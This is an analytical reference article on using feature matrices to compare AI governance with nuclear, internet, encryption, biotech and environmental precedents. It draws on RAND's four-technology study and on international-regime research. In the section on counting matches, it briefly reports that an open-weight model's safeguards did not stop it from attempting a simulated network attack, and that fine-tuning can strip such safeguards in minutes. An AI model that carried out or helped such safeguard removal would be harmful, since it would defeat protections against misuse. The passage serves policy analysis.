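# Feature matrices for comparing AI with earlier governance precedents

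## What a feature matrix is, and the precedents and dimensions it compares

A feature matrix is a table that scores several cases on the same set of properties, called dimensions. In the study of AI governance, one case is AI and the others are precedents, meaning earlier technologies or problems together with the rules and institutions that people built to govern them. Examples include nuclear technology and its inspectors, and climate change and its treaties. The author uses the scores to reach a verdict, usually about which precedent AI most resembles and what follows for policy.

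Such comparisons already influence proposals for AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has called for a pause in some AI research, much as biologists once paused some experiments on DNA. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, compares AI with four technologies. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to reuse parts of their governance. The nuclear comparison is especially common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

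The smallest useful matrix has two cases and two dimensions:

| Case | Scarce physical input? | Who led early development? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes (fissile material) | States |
| AI, as frontier training runs | Yes (advanced chips) | Private companies |

A frontier training run builds one of the most capable AI models on a very large number of specialised chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the likeness behind the first column, which is that nuclear material and advanced chips both have civilian and military uses, are expensive to make, can be counted, and come from a concentrated supply chain. The second column records a difference that often comes up in the work Hatz reviews. A reasonable verdict would be "partial fit", because rules on the supply of chips could follow nuclear practice, but binding private companies needs some other model.

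Even here, the conclusion depends on choices made outside the table. Someone who counts matches will find the two cases half alike, while someone who thinks scarce inputs matter far more than ownership will find them very similar. The scores also depend on the unit of analysis, meaning what exactly the author counts as "AI". If the second row described open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the "yes" under scarce inputs would be much weaker, since copying a file takes no rare material.

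### The six usual precedents

The usual precedent from nuclear technology is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 sets out what states have promised, and the agency checks whether they comply. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats this division of labour as one of the clearest analogues for advanced AI. The agency also gives technical help to states that want nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

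Climate change provides two different precedents. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the science, and under the Paris Agreement of 2015, states set their own emissions targets and report on them. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) liked how the IPCC combines independently built models into one assessment, but noted that its need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates.

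In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets common standards, and national authorities such as the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States and the Civil Aviation Authority in Britain certify aircraft. The British authority calls international cooperation "vital", according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing on what AI policy could learn from other regulated sectors.

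The biotechnology precedent is usually the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, attended by about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials. Researchers had voluntarily stopped certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The participants agreed that the work could resume under restrictions, which American guidelines then adopted. Researchers have followed later rules less consistently. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from edited embryos, in breach of Chinese regulations, and leading scientists then disagreed about whether a new moratorium would help.

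The internet's governance is largely private. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops technical standards through open documents called Requests for Comments, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit, coordinates domain names. The American government paid for much of the early network but handed its infrastructure to private operators in 1995. Vermeer recounts that the IETF once turned down a request from the American government to change its protocols to ease lawful access to communications.

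Finance is the precedent for standards without a treaty. Central banks and banking supervisors on the Basel Committee agree on how much capital banks should hold and leave each country to write the standard into its own law. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering in a similar way, and its members review one another's compliance.

### The six usual dimensions

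Verifiability is how well outsiders can check whether the parties are keeping a rule. One could measure it as the chance that inspectors would catch a violation of a given size before it did damage, along with how much secret or commercial information they would have to see. It might matter because a government that cannot tell whether its rival is complying has little reason to restrain itself. Much of the literature in Hatz's review holds that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material. Baker, one of the reviewed authors, partly disagrees, arguing that the difficulty could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has already handled if inspectors concentrate on hardware and the methods are developed in advance. Hickey, another reviewed author, concludes from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles that verification is easier when permitted systems look different from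 restricted ones, so verifiability may depend partly on design.

A physical chokepoint is a scarce input or facility through which governments can exercise control. It can be measured by the number of suppliers, their market share, and the time a determined buyer would need to build a substitute. Vermeer's history of encryption shows why this might matter. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption products for two decades, but motivated users still got them because the controls applied mostly to knowledge and software. Nuclear non-proliferation efforts have concentrated on fissile material, weapons tests and missiles, all of which inspectors can watch or count. Chips fall somewhere between encryption and these nuclear targets. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, favour controls on computing hardware but point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium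 because they give off no radiation, and that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel.

State or private control concerns who directs a technology's development. It could be measured by who pays for the research, owns the facilities and buys the first products. Treaties bind states and reach companies only through national law, so a regime designed for state laboratories may need an extra layer of national law when companies run the laboratories. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a government commission ownership of all fissionable material, and nothing comparable happened at the start of AI. The score can change over time for a single technology. Encryption was almost entirely a government business until the 1970s, when banks and other firms found that they needed it too.

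Pace of change is how quickly a technology improves or alters. It matters for governance relative to how quickly governments can act, so a possible measure compares the time it takes for performance on a fixed test to double with the time governments take to agree on a rule and put it into force. Vermeer relates this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can easily change a technology's design while it is new but cannot yet see its effects, and by the time they see the effects, the technology has become hard to change. A faster technology leaves less time between those two points. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has gaps, which makes it a worrying model for anyone who expects AI to move quickly.

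Diffusion is how fast and how widely a capability spreads beyond those who first had it. It differs from pace because a technology can improve rapidly while staying in very few hands. One could measure diffusion by counting the states or firms that have the capability each year, or by the cost of reproducing it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats diffusion as the key difference between AI and nuclear technology, because fission needs rare materials and complex plants, whereas models spread cheaply once someone releases their parameters. The number of parties to any agreement and the time available to negotiate it both depend on diffusion.

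The nuclear record also shows that diffusion is hard to score. President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which gave them up. The treaty and the inspectors may have caused some of that restraint. If so, a low score for nuclear diffusion partly measures the success of nuclear governance rather than a natural property of the bomb.

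The type of harm covers several things that a single word in a cell tends to hide: the size of the worst plausible event, whether damage arrives suddenly or accumulates, whether it is reversible, and whether it is accidental or intentional. Aviation regulators can investigate crashes and near misses and improve the rules afterwards, but nobody would want to rely on that method for nuclear war. Greenhouse gases do damage gradually, while trouble at one bank can spread to others within days. A separate question is whether people agree about the harm. Vermeer thought in 2024 that AI catastrophe scenarios lacked the detail and rigour of nuclear ones, and doubted that speculative risks could support a strong consensus.

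These six are common choices, but the list isn't fixed. Vermeer's table has only four rows. It is also an open question how closely two people scoring the same case would agree.

### Three uses of a matrix

The most ambitious use of a feature matrix is to choose a governance model. An author finds the precedent whose scores are most like AI's and recommends similar institutions for AI. For this to work, the matrix has to include the properties that made the original institutions succeed or fail, because two technologies might match on five dimensions and differ on the one that determined whether the institutions worked.

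A second use is to predict how difficult cooperation will be, without recommending that anyone copy a precedent. This requires knowing how well cooperation went in each precedent, which a simple table of similarities leaves out. It also requires scoring the problem as it stood before anyone governed it. Specialists call these initial features, such as incentives to cheat and the number of actors, the problem structure. In the nuclear diffusion score, problem structure is hard to separate from the effects of governance. An author who scores nuclear weapons as slow to spread, and then predicts from that score that slow-spreading technologies are easy to govern, may be reasoning in a circle, because governance may have slowed the spread.

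Authors can also use a matrix to borrow parts of a precedent. Overall similarity then hardly matters, because the author is looking at particular columns and functions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* relays a proposal for four kinds of international AI institution, each with its own precedents: a scientific assessment body like the IPCC, a body for standards and monitoring like the IAEA or FATF, a joint safety research project like the physics laboratory CERN, and an initiative to widen access, like the vaccine alliance Gavi or the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank. The IAEA appears twice, for two unrelated functions, so a low score on verifiability would count heavily against copying its inspections but would matter much less for its fuel bank.

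Precedents can also help identify policies that AI governance should not copy. Hatz argues that a difference between AI and nuclear technology is sometimes useful to find because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI. Failed nuclear policies are useful too. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux concludes that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead, a lesson that does not depend on technical similarities between AI and nuclear technology.

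### Where the method comes from

The feature matrix has two close forerunners, both from scholars who worried about the use of history in foreign policy. One is structured, focused comparison, which the political scientist Alexander George had described in print by 1979. George and Bennett explain in *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison* that the method is "structured" because the researcher asks the same general questions of every case, and "focused" because it examines only certain aspects of each. George wanted to discourage decision-makers from relying on a single historical analogy.

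A matrix provides the structure almost automatically, since every row has the same columns. The method's other conditions are harder to meet. All the cases should be instances of one class of event, and the researcher should not choose them merely because they are interesting or well documented. The researcher should also include variables that policymakers can influence. George and Bennett add that the standard questions are of little use unless they reflect a theory and a research objective. Nuclear weapons, bank capital and internet protocols do not obviously belong to one class. They might in a study of how states agree on technical standards, but that study would need different columns from a study of how states restrain dangerous technologies.

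The other forerunner is a pair of lists from *Thinking in Time* (1986), by the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May. According to the ASPI Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?*, they believed that policymakers will reason from history regardless, so the task is to help them do it better. Officials facing a new situation should first write down what is known, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone offers an analogy, they should then list its likenesses to the present and its differences. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) reports May's rule of thumb that officials with fewer than three of each should keep talking. Neustadt and May's example of good practice was the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which President Kennedy's advisers tested their analogies and dropped several, including the Suez Crisis.

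Neustadt and May's lists compare the present with one past episode at a time. Garzon (2023), in *Book Review of Thinking Time*, reports the political scientist Margaret Jane Wyszomirski's complaint that their book never systematically compares its own cases with one another. A matrix allows that comparison, but reducing each likeness to a cell makes the reasoning behind it harder to see. By 2017, scholars were comparing AI with several precedents at once. That year, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan drew lessons for American policy from nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology, according to the Defense & Aerospace Report's *Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs* (2017).

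Researchers who compare AI with precedents have since taken five main approaches. Vermeer matches AI's features to a governance model, with a different model for each way the technology might develop. Researchers on international regimes compare the structure of problems and ask which kinds states manage to solve. Researchers on dual-use technology and arms control test individual dimensions against the agreements that states did or did not reach. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) combines ratings of five conditions into one number, the Tragedy Index. Others borrow separate functions from several precedents, and some of them expect a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions with no single one in charge. Critics of all five approaches hold that AI differs too much from any earlier case for similarity scores to guide policy.

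## Matching features to a governance model: RAND's four-technology comparison

Vermeer compares four earlier technologies with only one branch of AI, generative AI, which includes chatbots. Even this branch has many uses, with different users, costs and risks. No precedent fits all of them, but each earlier technology may hold lessons for the kinds of AI that share its features. Treating AI as many things avoids the question of whether it is really like nuclear weapons or the internet, on which arguments over precedents often stall.

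The best case for this conditional matching is that governance tools need certain conditions to work. Inspectors need objects they can find and count, and a voluntary research pause needs researchers who broadly agree about the danger. If a kind of AI meets a tool's conditions, there is more reason than surface resemblance to expect the tool to work. If AI later changes and the condition no longer holds, the recommendation no longer applies. People who disagree about where AI is heading can still accept the same rule and debate the narrower question of whether its condition holds.

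### The table and its missing column

Besides drawing on precedents that others had already proposed for AI, Vermeer wanted four technologies that differ enough from one another to offer a variety of lessons. The criteria are features that one or more of the four share, and Vermeer calls them a subset, not a complete list. This is a loose filter, since a feature can pass it without any evidence that it helped a regime to succeed. These are the scores:

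| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to security or safety | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Barriers to entry are high | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A "dual use" technology has both civilian and military applications. The "no" for genetic engineering in that row describes biotechnology policy at the time of the 1975 Asilomar meeting. Encryption gets a "no" for physical assets even though it runs on computers, because it consists mainly of knowledge and software.

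The table has no column for AI, so readers have to build one from the text, where Vermeer compares AI with each technology in turn. Like nuclear technology, AI is dual use and requires a very high level of equipment and expertise, but its end products are digital. Like the internet, it developed mainly around civilian uses, but people have associated AI, unlike the internet, with dangers to human safety from the start. Like encryption, it is a nonphysical product that depends heavily on computing hardware, though the security risks under discussion are probably larger for AI. As in genetic engineering, private developers lead the work, and researchers themselves often point out the risks.

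These remarks would not fit into a single column for AI, because the comparison with nuclear technology puts the barriers to AI development very high, while one of the futures Vermeer later considers has hardly any. Leaving the column out is therefore defensible as long as AI's scores come from somewhere else, and Vermeer draws them from three scenarios.

### The verdicts and the reasons for them

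Elements of nuclear governance may be useful if AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, is dual use, and involves physical assets that governments can monitor or control. In this scenario, a government cares more about military advantage and human safety than about commercial benefits. Even adversaries might then join shared arrangements if they agreed that certain dangers must be avoided. Vermeer thinks an "IAEA for AI" could help if all parties agreed on the need to reduce those risks. It should assure other countries that they can benefit from AI without building their own research programmes, which might add to the global risk. Nuclear history is also evidence against trying to keep the technology in one country. President Truman thought Americans alone should be "trustees of this new force", and that view persisted for years after it had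 stopped being realistic.

If AI development poses minimal risks to government interests and human safety, the internet is the useful analogue. Governments would fund promising work that lacks commercial backing, sustain research when private investment falls, and step in on matters such as privacy and biased decisions. They would leave most of the rest to private bodies that work by consensus. This suited the early internet because its developers shared a culture of openness and nobody saw an overt threat to safety. The signatories of a 2023 joint statement hosted by Mozilla argued that similar openness and broad access are the way to make AI safe. Vermeer replies that supporters of an internet model would have to explain how it handles serious risks and rivals who do not share its norms.

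Genetic engineering is the suggested model for AI that carries substantial risks but that almost anyone can develop. On this view, where controls will not work, governance has to rely on norms that developers accept. In the 1970s, biologists themselves raised concerns about genetic engineering and asked the National Academy of Sciences for guidance. The bodies that responded mostly gathered and clarified researchers' views instead of imposing rules. For AI in the United States, Vermeer suggests giving this role to trusted organisations such as the National Academies and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An international body might be modelled on the World Health Organization.

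This is the weakest of the verdicts, and much of the evidence against it comes from Vermeer's own account. The pause of the 1970s worked among a fairly small group of researchers who agreed that the risks were real and kept to technical questions. Later debates about editing human embryos involved more people, more money and harder ethical questions, and consensus broke down. AI looks more like the embryo case. Vermeer finds no comparable consensus on its risks and accepts that agreement may be out of reach. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, Vermeer notes, even many of the signatories ignored it. The text names consensus among the characteristics that will determine which approach to AI works, but the table omits it, so the table alone doesn't show that the recommended model depends on something AI lacks.

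RAND's comparison includes encryption as a warning. In the 1970s the National Security Agency, which collects foreign communications for the American government, tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding research on cryptography. When that failed, it told a professional society of engineers that a planned symposium would violate arms-export rules, and Congress held hearings. The agency did better after 1979, when it began talking with academics and agreed with them on limited security review. That agreement gradually broke down as banks, shops and hospitals came to need strong encryption and businesses felt shut out of the decisions. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm, and the government lifted most of the export restrictions within a few years.

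The policy did damage that outlasted it. Vermeer cites some evidence that American software firms lost market share to foreign competitors. Export rules also led engineers to build deliberately weak options into technical standards, and in 2023 researchers found vulnerabilities linked to that practice in a radio standard that public safety organisations use. For AI, Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any mechanism that relies heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights (a model's trained parameters), and should avoid policies that set national security against economic strength.

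The American government has since run something close to a test of both lessons. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. The economic complaint came at once, when a technology industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) said that the perception that Washington could switch off a model abroad made American AI harder to sell, while the administration was trying to promote AI exports. The legal basis was also awkward because, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, a Biden-era rule was due to create the export category that would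 have covered model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

Enforcement in this episode does not look much like enforcement for encryption, though. The order took effect within days because the company ran the models itself and could withdraw them. Nobody could have withdrawn encryption software already on customers' computers. Vermeer's table separates physical from nonphysical assets, but both products are nonphysical, so the table does not capture this difference. Enforcement seems to depend on whether copies have left the developer's control.

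### Counting matches

Vermeer never adds up matches between AI and the precedents. The counts here are this reference's own, calculated from Vermeer's cells, and they show how much the result depends on which unit of analysis fills the missing AI column. Each row where a kind of AI has the same score as a precedent counts as one match. The internet's "decreasing over time" matches neither "yes" nor "no".

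Frontier AI gets a "yes" on four features. On barriers to development, Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of developing leading systems grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries hold about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. Frontier AI gets its "yes" for physical assets because of the chips it needs.

Open-weight AI gets a "yes" for risk and for dual use, and a "no" for barriers and for physical assets. The evidence on risk is fairly direct. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to get through. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the model completed the attack once in ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. *The Open-Weight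 Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) also cites a British finding that a few dozen training examples can remove the safeguards on downloadable models in minutes.

Another kind of AI is cheap to develop but still needs hardware that governments can control. Gomes argues for a similar arrangement, in which model weights circulate widely while mechanisms built into the chips monitor what people run on them. This kind scores yes, yes, no, yes.

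| Kind of AI | Scores, in the order of Vermeer's rows | Nuclear | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Yes, yes, yes, yes | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Open-weight AI | Yes, yes, no, no | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Accessible AI on controllable hardware | Yes, yes, no, yes | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Frontier AI is a perfect match for nuclear technology, and open-weight AI is a perfect match for encryption. Two analysts could use the same precedents and method, score honestly and still recommend opposite policies because one was thinking of a guarded data centre and the other of a file on a public website. For accessible AI on controllable hardware, the count is a three-way tie between an inspection regime, professional norms and a policy that Vermeer regards as a failure.

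Open-weight AI matches encryption on every row, but the number of matches does not show which precedent to follow. For risky AI with low barriers, Vermeer recommends learning from genetic engineering, which open-weight AI matches on only two rows. The recommendation is based on how the two earlier policies turned out, which the table does not record. Encryption, though the closest precedent, is mainly useful here as an example of what to avoid.

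Counting matching features and applying Vermeer's rules can give different answers even for a harmless model. Suppose a freely downloadable model poses no serious risk but otherwise has the same scores as open-weight AI. It matches encryption on three rows and the internet on two, so a count favors encryption, but Vermeer's rule for low-risk AI favors the internet. The count gives every row the same weight, whereas under the rule the choice is decided by risk alone.

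### Does the unit of analysis undermine the method?

A defender of Vermeer would accept that the winner changes from row to row. The verdicts are conditional because different kinds of AI call for different treatment, and Vermeer concludes that AI "is like all these examples, and none of them". On this view, the counts undermine only claims to have found the one right precedent for AI. An analyst who first states the unit and limits the verdict to it need not retract that verdict when somebody else scores another unit differently.

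I think this reply answers the charge of inconsistency, because the analyst with the data centre and the analyst with the file can both be right. It does less to show that the conditions are clear enough to apply.

Kimi K3 is a good test of the comparison because very few organisations could train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but anyone with enough hardware can run a copy after its release. The row in Vermeer's table concerns barriers to development, so the model might score "yes" if the row is read literally. The "no" above reflects how easily others can obtain and modify the model. With a "yes", nuclear technology and encryption tie at three matches each, and the internet and genetic engineering fall to one. None of Vermeer's scenarios covers this combination of high risk, high development costs and no controllable asset. Vermeer comes closest in remarking that the nuclear model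 would be less applicable if AI turned out to have no physical assets comparable to fissile material.

The unit of analysis has to be chosen for the precedents as well as for AI. Hatz found that researchers use "nuclear" to mean quite different things, including the control of a new weapon, the safety regulation of power plants and the cybersecurity of nuclear facilities. A single nuclear column doesn't show which of these is being compared, and a single AI column would have the same problem.

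A more practical difficulty is that Vermeer's whole exercise depends on people being able to effectively separate AI research and development into categories of this kind. The categories are real at any given moment. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on a benchmark of 41 software vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of exploit, while the best closed models averaged about twenty. But capabilities do not stay in one category for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months in general capability. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate of four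 to seven months.

If those lags persist, a dangerous capability that first appears in a closed frontier model, where nuclear-style controls might suit it, could be available for download within a year. Controls at the frontier would then allow some months to fix vulnerable software or prepare other defences. That delay may well be worth having, but the controls would not contain the capability in the way non-proliferation policy aims to contain nuclear weapons. Vermeer advises policymakers to watch for changes in the technology and adapt, but the scenarios each describe a settled state and offer little guidance on governing a capability that is about to move from one scenario to another.

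## Comparing problem structure: what research on international regimes measured

Vermeer's rows describe technologies, but many scholars of international relations start with the states that would have to cooperate. They ask what each state would gain from an agreement, what it would gain by cheating, and whether the others would find out. On this view, a precedent can be useful for AI because states faced a similar problem structure, even if the technologies are very different. Unlike Vermeer, these scholars have also tested, at least roughly, whether their dimensions correlate with success.

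Ozone depletion and climate change would sit side by side in a table of physical features, but that similarity can mislead. Both involve invisible gases that spread through the atmosphere and do harm worldwide, and in both cases governments agreed on a general convention and then on a protocol with binding targets. In *Intergovernmental Institutions*, Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues (2020) describe rapid and substantial cuts in the gases that damage ozone and far less effective action on climate. They attribute much of this difference to the problems themselves. Manufacturers had cheap and profitable substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Fossil fuels had no such substitutes, and powerful states and companies resisted giving them up.

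### Malign and benign problems

The political scientist Arild Underdal calls hard cooperation problems malign and easy ones benign. In a benign problem, the parties want much the same thing and mainly need to coordinate. He traces malignancy to incongruity, asymmetry and cumulative cleavages.

Incongruity means that a state's own costs and benefits are a poor guide to those of the whole group. Suppose that cutting pollution costs a country 10 and brings benefits worth 30, spread evenly over ten countries, including itself. The group gains 20 overall, but the country that cuts pollution receives only 3 in benefits and so loses 7.

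Asymmetry means the parties are in different positions, so their interests conflict. A country that pollutes a river keeps the profits from its factories while its downstream neighbour gets the dirty water. By contrast, two countries that overfish the same lake are both harmed, which makes a deal easier.

Cleavages are cumulative when the same parties lose on every issue. If a state would lose on one issue and win on another, negotiators can trade one against the other, but a state that would lose on every issue has little reason to sign an agreement.

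Whether states solve a problem also depends on what Underdal calls problem-solving capacity. This includes the institutional setting (for example, whether a majority can make decisions), the distribution of power, and the skill and energy of the people leading the negotiations. The relevant balance of power is between "pushers", who want a strong regime, and "laggards", who resist one.

### Two databases of regimes

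*Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (Miles, Underdal and colleagues, 2002) tested these ideas on fourteen regimes, in work known as the Oslo-Seattle project. Twelve concerned the environment or natural resources, and the other two were satellite telecommunications and nuclear non-proliferation. Because fourteen is too few for statistical analysis, the team split regimes into components, or into phases before and after a major change, which produced 44 cases, 37 of them usable. The researchers wrote case studies and then turned them into scores on 33 variables. The score for problem type, for instance, ran from 1 (mostly benign) to 4 (strongly malign).

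The researchers measured success in two ways. One was how far states had changed their behaviour compared with what they would have done without the regime. The other was how close the outcome came to the collective optimum, the point at which no party could gain more without another losing. The second standard is much harder to meet, and both rely on the researchers' judgement about hypothetical outcomes.

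When a regime with high capacity dealt with a well-understood problem that was not malign, the odds of a significant improvement in behaviour were nineteen to one, a probability of 95 per cent. When a regime with low capacity faced a malign and poorly understood problem, the odds were one to eight, or about 11 per cent. Because these situations differ in capacity and understanding as well as malignancy, the gap does not show the effect of malignancy alone. Malignancy turned out not to be critical by itself, but it was damaging when the problem was also poorly understood.

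The International Regimes Database, built by Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn, is larger, covering 23 environmental regimes divided into 92 parts. Two experts independently scored 80 of the parts and one expert scored the other 12, producing 172 sets of scores on more than 200 variables. Because most parts were scored twice, these sets are not independent cases. The experts judged that the regime had a large causal effect on states' behaviour in 52 of 80 instances where states met or exceeded its requirements. Regimes did better at reaching their stated goals than at solving the underlying problem.

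In *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2011), Breitmeier, Underdal and Young ran the same basic model on both databases. Each of them had helped build one of the two. The figures below are average correlations with success after controlling for one other variable at a time, and can range from −1 to 1.

| Measure of success | Poor understanding of the problem | Malignancy | Power favouring pushers |
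|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo-Seattle: change in behaviour | −0.36 | −0.11 | 0.40 |
| Oslo-Seattle: problem solving | −0.31 | −0.12 | 0.21 |
| Regimes Database: compliance | −0.30 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| Regimes Database: regime's contribution to improving the problem | −0.20 | −0.31 | −0.15 |

Poor understanding and malignancy both go with worse results in every row. The results for power are mixed, since powerful pushers seem to help in one database and hurt in the other. This may be partly because powerful pushers matter mainly when interests clash. In the Regimes Database, the correlation between pushers' power and compliance is 0.53 where interests are most incompatible and −0.14 where interests largely converge. But the pattern reverses if one measures malignancy by incentives to defect rather than by incompatible interests.

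The most consistent finding links high effectiveness to a solid understanding of the problem. Breitmeier and colleagues also used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of yes-or-no conditions that go with an outcome. In the Oslo-Seattle data, all but one of the combinations that led to high effectiveness included a solid understanding of the problem, and in the Regimes Database all of them did. Understanding was never enough on its own, but this is a good reason to give shared understanding its own column in an AI matrix. The six usual dimensions touch on it only as a side question about the type of harm, and Vermeer's table leaves it out.

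In the same study, a basic model using problem structure and capacity correctly sorted 73 per cent of cases in the Regimes Database into high and low compliance. For contributions to improving the problem, it sorted 63 per cent correctly, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. Both scores come from the cases used to fit the model, which would probably do worse on new ones. The researchers' model of changes within regimes over time missed every decline that had occurred. Adding how demanding and detailed a regime's rules were to the basic model raised its score for compliance to 87 per cent, which seems to suggest that clever design can make up for a difficult problem.

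### Why the most successful regime may not have the best design

That hope may be premature, because states might write demanding rules only when they are already willing to follow them. Mitchell (2006) explains in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* that a regime can do well because its rules are good or because its problem is easy. States choose rules to suit the problem, so researchers cannot simply control for the problem's difficulty and credit any remaining success to the rules.

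Mitchell compares the Montreal Protocol on ozone with the convention on trade in endangered species. Only a limited number of facilities made ozone-depleting substances, whereas millions of people could trade illegally in wildlife. This difference made the Montreal Protocol easier to enforce, but it also influenced the monitoring and enforcement provisions that states adopted. So when the ozone treaty performs better, it is hard to tell how much its provisions contributed. If the problem completely dictated the design, the institution would have no influence of its own, but Mitchell thinks this is unlikely because negotiators have real choices.

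The proposed remedy is to compare regimes that deal with very similar problems. For example, eight multilateral agreements cover tuna fishing on the high seas. Two never entered into force, and under the rest states have tried quotas, minimum fish sizes, closed seasons and limits on fishing effort. If one agreement works better than another, its rules are a more plausible explanation than they would be in a comparison between a tuna agreement and an ozone agreement. Mitchell criticises earlier studies for comparing regimes that deal with dissimilar problems, including the Oslo-Seattle project, which did so deliberately.

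A typical AI matrix does the same thing on a larger scale. Its author might recommend inspections for AI because nuclear inspections have a better record than rules on gene editing, but the inspectors may have had an easier job because they were counting fissile material. Records are also hard to compare because success means different things for different problems. A fisheries agreement succeeds if catches fall and later recover to a sustainable level, while a whaling ban succeeds if catches stay down.

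### Separating the parts of a problem

Mitchell also objects to using malignancy as a single score. The score is convenient for judging how hard a problem is, but it discards details that would help predict what kind of institution states will build. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) keeps those details separate by describing problems with four variables. It assumes that states deliberately design institutions to suit their problems.

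Distribution is conflict over which agreement to choose. When Canada and the United States divide a known salmon catch, any increase in one country's share reduces the other's.

Enforcement is the strength of the incentive to cheat. Koremenos and colleagues suggest measuring it by how much states would have to value the future for cooperation to last. In a standard textbook version, two states interact over repeated rounds. Each gets R per round when both comply and P when both cheat, and a state that cheats while the other complies gets T. If one act of cheating ends cooperation for good, complying is worthwhile only when the discount factor (the value of a gain next round relative to the same gain now) is at least (T − R) / (T − P). With R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, the threshold is 0.5. If T rises to 21, the threshold becomes 0.9, and only very patient states will cooperate. An agreement on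 technical standards may have no enforcement problem, because a state that departs from the standard mostly hurts itself.

The number-of-actors variable covers everyone whose actions affect the outcome, along with differences in their size and power. Uncertainty can be about what others are doing, what they want, or how the world works. The first kind is close to verifiability in the usual AI matrix. Distribution, meaning who gets what, has no equivalent in that matrix, which is a serious omission if it turns out to be the main obstacle to an AI agreement.

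The regime databases link poor understanding to failure, but Koremenos and colleagues argue that uncertainty about how the world works can sometimes make cooperation easier. One reason might be that states have less to fight over when they cannot tell who will benefit from a rule. An AI matrix with a single column for "uncertainty" would hide that possibility.

The project tries to explain how institutions are designed, including their membership, voting rules and flexibility, but does not measure whether they work. One of its conjectures is that membership will be more restrictive when the enforcement problem is more severe. Thompson applies the approach to the climate regime in *Rational Design in Motion* and asks whether uncertainty explains the regime's flexibility. Koremenos later examined a random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations. About half had provisions for settling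 disputes, and these were more common where states faced harder problems, such as strong incentives to cheat. This supports the idea that states match designs to problems, but it also makes Mitchell's warning more serious, because a closer match makes it harder to separate the effect of a design from that of the problem.

### Ozone, climate and three AI problems

None of these studies scored AI, so scoring it means applying their definitions. AI needs at least three rows, because agreeing on shared safety standards, restraining a race between leading states and preventing misuse are different cooperation problems. Every entry is a judgement, including those for ozone and climate.

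| Problem | Incentive to cheat | Conflict over terms | Who must cooperate | Shared understanding | Ease of spotting cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, late 1980s | Moderate | Moderate | Few producers | Incomplete | Fairly high |
| Climate | Strong | Severe | Most states | Good | Moderate |
| AI: shared safety standards | Weak if compliance is cheap | Moderate | Few developers | Poor | Fairly high |
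| AI: racing | Strong if a lead is decisive | Severe | Few states | Poor | Low |
| AI: misuse | Strong for those who profit from release | Moderate | Few before release, many after | Partial | Low |

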